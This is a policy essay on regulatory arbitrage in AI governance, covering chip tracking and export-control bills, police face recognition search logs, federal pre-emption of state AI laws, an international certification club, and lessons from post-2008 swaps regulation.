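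The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said to him, "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster's account is consistent with the software Nvidia had already built, but a tool that works for cooperative customers may fail when a chip's owner tries to defeat it.

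The bill had not become law by early December. In July, the Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026) named it among three chip bills likely to go into the Senate's annual defence bill. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip measures to that bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed.

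In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). Egan and Heim had proposed something similar for cloud companies. Rewards could help because an employee may know about a nominee owner or an extracted key that no routine check would find.

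### Logs of police searches

Police face recognition searches also go through an intermediary, the agency or company that runs the system. It can refuse to release a result until an officer records who wants the search, for which case and why. Maine's Bureau of Motor Vehicles and State Police already keep such logs.

A search log is more useful if it records who wanted the result as well as who ran the search. When an officer in Leander ran a search for a detective in Austin, a log that recorded only the account holder would have shown an ordinary Leander search. A log that also required the name and department of the person who wanted the result would have shown a request from a city with a ban, and software could have flagged it. The officer could still lie, but a false entry would be a clearer offence than a favour for a colleague.

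For a long time, few agencies examined such records. In *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016), Georgetown Law's privacy centre found that 9 of 52 agencies said they audited face searches for misuse, and only one provided documents showing that its audits worked. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that 13 federal agencies did not know which outside face recognition systems their staff used. One agency first said its employees used none, then polled them and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches.

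Logs do reveal misuse when someone reads them. The clearest evidence comes from a related technology, cameras that record car number plates. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media obtained search logs for a camera network run by the company Flock and found more than 4,000 searches by local and state police that were for federal agencies or appeared to concern immigration. Officers had typed the reasons into the log themselves, and some of the searches were informal favours, much like the Leander searches.

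Journalists found those searches through a public records request, and no internal audit had stopped them. Officers who know that outsiders may read the log can also write only "investigation". A useful audit would therefore compare a random sample of entries with the case files, which takes staff time that a small department may not have.

### Privacy, cost and lost customers

Identity checks require companies to hold sensitive data about many people who have done nothing wrong. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, told the Commerce Department it had "grave concerns" about the effect of the proposed cloud rule on businesses and on users who value their privacy. As concessions, the department had left out national identity numbers and proposed requiring providers to restrict which employees could see the records. Egan and Heim's proposal would require more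 information from each customer, including owners' home addresses, but would cover far fewer customers.

A harder privacy problem is verifying what customers say they use the chips for, because some cloud services encrypt a customer's work so thoroughly that the provider cannot see it. Egan and Heim would infer the purpose from the number of chips, how the provider has connected them and how long they run, since training and answering users' questions tend to need different arrangements. This protects customers' secrets, but the inference can be wrong, so it would be a weak way to enforce section 744.24's exemption for recommendation systems.

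Providers could detect split orders by comparing their customer lists, but rivals that share them may break competition law. One technical answer is private set intersection, which lets two companies learn which customers they have in common without revealing the rest. It works only if a customer uses the same identity at both companies.

Writing an identity programme costs a small firm proportionally more than a large one. BIS estimated that its 2024 proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 American companies. It reached the higher number by assuming that every telecommunications reseller in the country also resells cloud services, which it thought unlikely. Nearly all of those resellers are small firms, and BIS would have let them adopt a larger provider's programme.

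American companies also fear losing foreign customers to competitors that ask fewer questions. This objection was strong against the 2024 proposal, which applied to American providers. It is weaker against the November 2026 rule, which also covers foreign companies' data centres if they use American chips.

Location checks raise a similar worry, because foreign buyers may not want hardware that reports to an American company. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, and Nvidia said its chips contain no back doors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, replies that locating chips by timing a signal protects privacy, and that officials who can verify where chips are will be able to approve more exports. The timing gives only a rough distance from a server, which reveals little about a customer's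 work. But the government would decide whether to approve more exports, and the bill's supporters in Congress mostly want tighter controls.

Critics also doubted that the cloud proposal would work. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, shared the proposal's aim in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but called its measures ineffective. Georgetown University researchers Feldgoise and Dohmen, in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, supported the identity checks despite their limits but advised BIS to delay the reporting requirement for AI training until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules.

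## Agreement between jurisdictions, and the case for tolerating differences

Identity and location checks make a route harder to use, but they don't remove the difference between laws that makes it worth using. Governments could try to remove that difference, but Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation* (2025), argue that any attempt involves a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. If countries keep different rules and let AI services cross their borders freely, companies and users can choose the loosest rules. If each country enforces its own rules at the border, developers have to build a separate product for each market or abandon some markets, and they lose the savings from building one model for everyone.

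### Four possible states of the world

Lancieri and colleagues model regulation as a game. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies decide whether to comply or evade. The government then steps up enforcement or puts up with the evasion, and companies can respond by leaving the market. When many governments play at once, the world can end up in one of four states:

- Multiple local regimes: countries keep their own rules and accept some arbitrage.
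- Harmonisation: countries bridge their differences through treaties, shared rules or recognition of one another's rules.
- Unilateral imposition: one large market sets a strict rule and companies follow it everywhere, as Apple did when it moved its phones to USB-C chargers after an EU law.
- Global fragmentation: each country insists on its own regime, and companies build separate products or stay out.

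The world shifts between these states as costs and politics change. Local regimes work well while compliance is cheap and companies gain little from scale. As differences between regimes become expensive, companies start to lobby for harmonisation. Competition authorities brought their merger reviews closer together partly because a single country could block a large international merger, and a blocked merger was very expensive. Security concerns work against harmonisation, because a government that sees AI as vital to national power will give up a lot to control it.

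Lancieri and colleagues expected governments to act alone on issues such as computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate selectively on others. The US chip rule of November 2026 and China's order to undo the Manus sale both fit that forecast. They also warned that countries might agree on common rules that suit companies. Uniform rules end arbitrage whether they are strict or weak, and the American dispute over state AI laws is largely about whether Congress will choose strict or weak ones.

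### A single rule from above

Under the US Constitution, a federal law can override state law on the same subject, which is called pre-emption. Congress had not passed a law pre-empting state AI laws by the end of November 2026, and the main attempts to override them had come from the executive branch, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

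In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to Biometric Update, the White House argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", but would let them enforce general child-protection laws. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting parts of laws like Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to pre-empt state law.

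Colorado weakened its 2024 AI act before any court could settle the challenges to it. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the act. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying the people affected. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since the governor had expressed reservations when he signed the original.

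Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill in June that would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework for advanced AI yet proposed, but judged that pre-empting state laws would make it do more harm than good.

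A federal ceiling stops states from going further than Congress, while a floor lets them. New York's law on advanced models gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, and California's gives them 15 days. Suppose Congress chose 15 days for the whole country:

| State | Own rule | With a federal ceiling | With a federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
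| California | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| A state with no rule | None | 15 days | 15 days |

The ceiling makes the law uniform by weakening New York's. The floor leaves a difference, but a smaller one than before.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risks. Despite the word "new", the clause targets existing laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

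The bill does have some strengths. It would require the largest developers to hire independent verifiers with access to their unredacted records. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model for 90 days at a time if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. State attorneys general could help enforce the act, which would partly protect the public if a later administration lost interest in enforcing it. States could keep their rules on their own use of AI, so the bill poses no obvious threat to bans on police face recognition.

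The bill's supporters complain mainly that state laws are fragmented, and Obernolte's office says the bill would prevent a "patchwork" of rules. A developer cannot escape New York's reporting duty by moving to Texas, so a ceiling would do little more than a floor to prevent arbitrage. A ceiling would, however, save developers the expense of tracking several sets of duties.

According to LegiScan, the bill's last recorded step was in July, when it was still in committee. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline that calls for a floor, and Democrats take control of the House in January. Under a floor, if a state required faster reports than Congress did but for fewer kinds of incident, a court or an agency would have to settle disputes over whether the state's law was more protective.

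### A club that restricts trade with outsiders

No government can impose a single AI rule on the world, but a group of countries could put economic pressure on others to adopt a common one. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would have to adopt minimum standards and show that it could enforce them. Members would refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to those countries.

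Aviation already works much like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. It cannot ground planes, but the US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country falls short of the international standards. Any country whose airlines want to fly to large markets therefore has a reason to regulate them properly.

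Trager and colleagues suggested, as one possible standard for AI, licensing models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies. The two thresholds roughly match, because 1,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed reach 10²⁴ operations in 29 days. The model threshold is now low, since the FRONTIER Act would start at 10²⁶ operations.

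A country's incentive to join the club grows as more countries join. In an invented example, a small country earns $1 billion a year from hosting developers who want to avoid other countries' rules, and exports $20 billion of goods and services made with AI. If club members buy 3 percent of those exports, staying out puts $600 million at risk, and the country does better as a haven. If they buy half, staying out puts $10 billion at risk, and the country does better by joining. Poorer countries could also ask the organisation to inspect companies for them, which would spare them the cost of building a regulator.

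Clubs often fail because each member would rather leave the punishing to others. Trager and colleagues would therefore make enforcement a condition of certification, requiring each member to write the trade restrictions into its own law. Punishment would then follow unless members agreed to prevent it. If one large market left, however, a series of others could follow.

Founding the club would be difficult. The most powerful countries share an interest in safe aviation, but they compete over AI, and some might use inspections to learn rivals' secrets. The ban on imports also looks much harder to apply than it did in 2023. A customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer designed a car part with help from an open-weight model, and so many companies now use AI that a strict ban could affect a large share of world trade. A workable club would probably restrict only models, hosted services and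 chips.

Nobody has set up such an organisation. The United States has threatened trade penalties against countries that tolerate evasion of its chip rule, but those countries had no part in writing the rule.

### Recognising foreign rules: swaps after 2008

Countries can also keep their own rules and recognize one another's as adequate, so a company that follows the law where it operates also counts as complying with the other country's. California's law on advanced models applies the same idea on a small scale by allowing state officials to let developers report incidents under a federal rule that is substantially equivalent or stricter. Financial regulators have tried recognition on a much larger scale.

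A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments, for example a fixed rate of interest for a variable one. Trades by the London office of AIG, an American insurer, led to the company's near collapse in 2008 and a $182 billion rescue. The next year, leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed on common reforms for swaps, with a deadline of the end of 2012 (Schwartz, 2013, *The CFTC's Cross-Border Guidance for Swaps and Substituted Compliance Regime*). In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which moved the most common swaps onto platforms open to all buyers and sellers.

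The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most American swaps, then had to decide how far the act applied abroad. Its 2013 guidance covered a US bank's foreign affiliate if the American parent guaranteed the affiliate's swaps. Under an arrangement called substituted compliance, the affiliate could often follow the host country's rules instead if they were comparable.

Almost every swap carried such a guarantee at the time, but the test counted only explicit promises, so the banks asked clients to sign new contracts that left the promise out. Trades between a London affiliate and a non-American client then fell outside most of the US rules. By mid-2014 the five largest US banks had changed hundreds of thousands of contracts, according to a lawyer's estimate in Levinson (2015), *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation*. US banks were trading as much as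 ever, but the data now counted their London affiliates as European banks. As a result, US banks' recorded monthly trades in one large market, for euro interest-rate swaps between dealers, fell from more than $1 trillion in January 2013 to $125 billion by August 2014.

The prices suggest that little else had changed. Clients who lose a parent company's guarantee should want better terms, but investors told Levinson that their prices were largely unaffected. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the changes cosmetic, arguing that a parent would have to rescue a failing affiliate to protect its own reputation. The banks answered that they had followed the law and that European trading platforms were turning them away to avoid American rules. Their trade association argued that contracts without guarantees reduced the risk to the United States.

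Regulators closed only part of the gap. In 2015, CFTC chairman Timothy Massad proposed applying US rules to these affiliates even without a guarantee, according to Fox Business' *CFTC Looks to Close Swaps Loophole for Large Banks*. The proposal covered only the collateral that parties set aside for certain swaps. *Double standards*, an article on the plan, noted that the affiliates would still escape US rules in all other respects.

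In 2020 the commission voted 3–2 for a rule that deferred substantially to foreign regulators (JD Supra, 2020). The rule kept the requirement of an explicit guarantee. It added a category for large foreign subsidiaries that pose a significant risk, but left out any whose parent the Federal Reserve supervises as a group, or whose home country has comparable rules on capital and collateral. In *Statement of Chairman Heath P. Tarbert in Support of Final Cross-Border Swap Rule*, Tarbert defended the approach as a way to focus on risks that Americans bear. The Federal Reserve supervises the big banks, so their affiliates largely stayed outside this category. That is defensible if the only worry is another bailout, but Congress had also wanted open trading to weaken the hold of a few large dealers, and supervising a bank's capital does not serve that goal.

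The episode has two lessons for AI rules. First, if a test depends on the wording of a contract, people can change the wording to avoid it. BIS's chip rule instead depends on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and removing a guarantee would not have defeated that test. Second, countries that plan to recognise one another's AI rules would need them to start at about the same time. The United States and Europe had agreed on similar reforms, but Europe's requirement to trade common swaps on regulated platforms began only in 2018, about four years after the American one.

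### The case for leaving differences in place

Jurisdictions can reasonably want different rules. Maine and San Francisco weigh privacy against safety differently in regulating police use of facial recognition, and a single national rule would overrule one of them without settling which was right.

Differences between jurisdictions also produce evidence about the effects of rules. If the whole EU had blocked ChatGPT on the same day as Italy, economists would have had no neighbouring countries to compare Italy with. A mistake in a local rule harms fewer people than the same mistake in a global one, and officials can correct it by copying a neighbour.

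Some rules are bad, and regulatory arbitrage lets people avoid them. China blocks ChatGPT, and a Chinese scientist who uses it anyway is getting around a restriction, like a company that rents forbidden chips. Many people who want to stop the company would defend the scientist. Tools that identify every user and trace every connection would help governments stop both.

Uniformity is also worth pursuing only if its benefits outweigh its burdens. San Francisco could probably prevent a few more face searches by outside agencies if it audited every police bulletin and telephone call, but the staff time might do more good elsewhere. The US licence requirement for five countries likewise burdens many customers who are not involved in smuggling.

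These arguments support letting jurisdictions set different rules much better than they support letting people get around those rules. When Austin's detectives send photographs to Leander, Leander's choice overrides that of Austin's voters. Respect for local choice is therefore a reason for Austin to enforce its ban against its own officers, and for the rest of Texas not to interfere with the ban. The argument from escape does support getting around a rule, but only when the rule is unjust, and the people doing so are poor judges of whether it is. Escape is also easier for a large company, which can open a subsidiary in Singapore, than for a small one, which has to obey the rule or give up the product.

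### When one permissive country is enough

Tolerance works badly when a looser rule in one place harms people in another. Trager and colleagues give the examples of a biological agent designed with AI in one country and released in another, and of propaganda and fraudulent emails aimed at people anywhere. The people at risk may have no vote in the country that allowed the tool.

Protection then depends on the most permissive supplier. Suppose 20 countries could each supply a dangerous model, and each has a 95 percent chance of keeping its restrictions in place. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all 20 keep them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. With three suppliers, it is about 86 percent. Controls on advanced chips, which come from few companies, are therefore more promising than controls on models that anyone can copy.

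A useful test is whether the stricter place can protect its own people by binding only those within its reach.

| Restriction | Who is harmed if another place is looser? | Can the stricter place protect itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Police face searches | People whom police identify with outside results | Largely, by forbidding its officers to request or use them |
| Scoring of job applicants | Applicants whose forms an employer sends abroad | Largely, by regulating the employer |
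| Sexualised images of real people | The person in the picture, wherever the user is | Partly, by acting against local users and platforms |
| Advanced chips for a rival's military | Countries that the military threatens | Only with the cooperation of the countries that control supply |
| Models that help people build weapons | Potentially anyone | Very little, once the weights are public |

The first two restrictions can vary between jurisdictions with little harm to outsiders, provided each enforces its own. The last two need agreement between jurisdictions, or a supplier powerful enough to act alone. Sexualised images fall in between, and the EU's rules for foreign providers are one way for a large market to extend its protection without a treaty.

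Governments can abuse the argument from cross-border harm, since a censor can call foreign news a cross-border harm. Trager and colleagues limit this danger by proposing only minimum standards that countries already agree on. That also limits what a club of countries can achieve, because its members may agree that nobody should help terrorists make a virus and still disagree about how to test whether a model could do so.

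### Is there a race to weaker rules?

Tolerating differences becomes more dangerous if governments weaken their rules to attract companies, because the differences then lower standards. Finance offers some evidence that this happens. London promoted its "light touch" regulation to attract banks, according to Levinson. The five largest US banks met the CFTC more than 300 times while it wrote its swaps rules, and the industry warned that applying strict rules abroad would lose American banks business. The commission then did not apply the rules to most of their unguaranteed foreign trading.

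The evidence that jurisdictions weaken their AI rules to compete with one another is mixed. Lancieri and colleagues read President Trump's January 2025 order, which withdrew several safety measures, as an invitation to companies to move to the United States. Other changes did not require a rival jurisdiction to offer weaker rules. Colorado weakened its law under pressure from the federal government and from companies. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems, saying that its technical standards were late. New Orleans relaxed its face recognition ban because of crime.

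Other governments have tightened their rules over the same period. Illinois lawmakers passed a law on advanced models in May 2026, after California and New York had adopted theirs, and the three are similar enough for one clause in Congress to target them all. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the 20, which include the EU and South Korea, address the same four functions in similar terms. They differ in nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define which general-purpose models they cover, only the EU and South Korea use a measurable property of the model. The study describes these as different shapes of regulation, "not a ranking from weak to strong". A long race to the bottom should have left more of these governments with no rules, although a survey at one moment cannot show which way rules are moving.

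The strongest evidence of a race to loosen AI rules would be a government that relaxed its rules to match a rival's and gained companies as a result. California is a small test of the opposite case, in which a government tightens its rules. Its 2025 safety law has not led OpenAI or Anthropic to move their headquarters.
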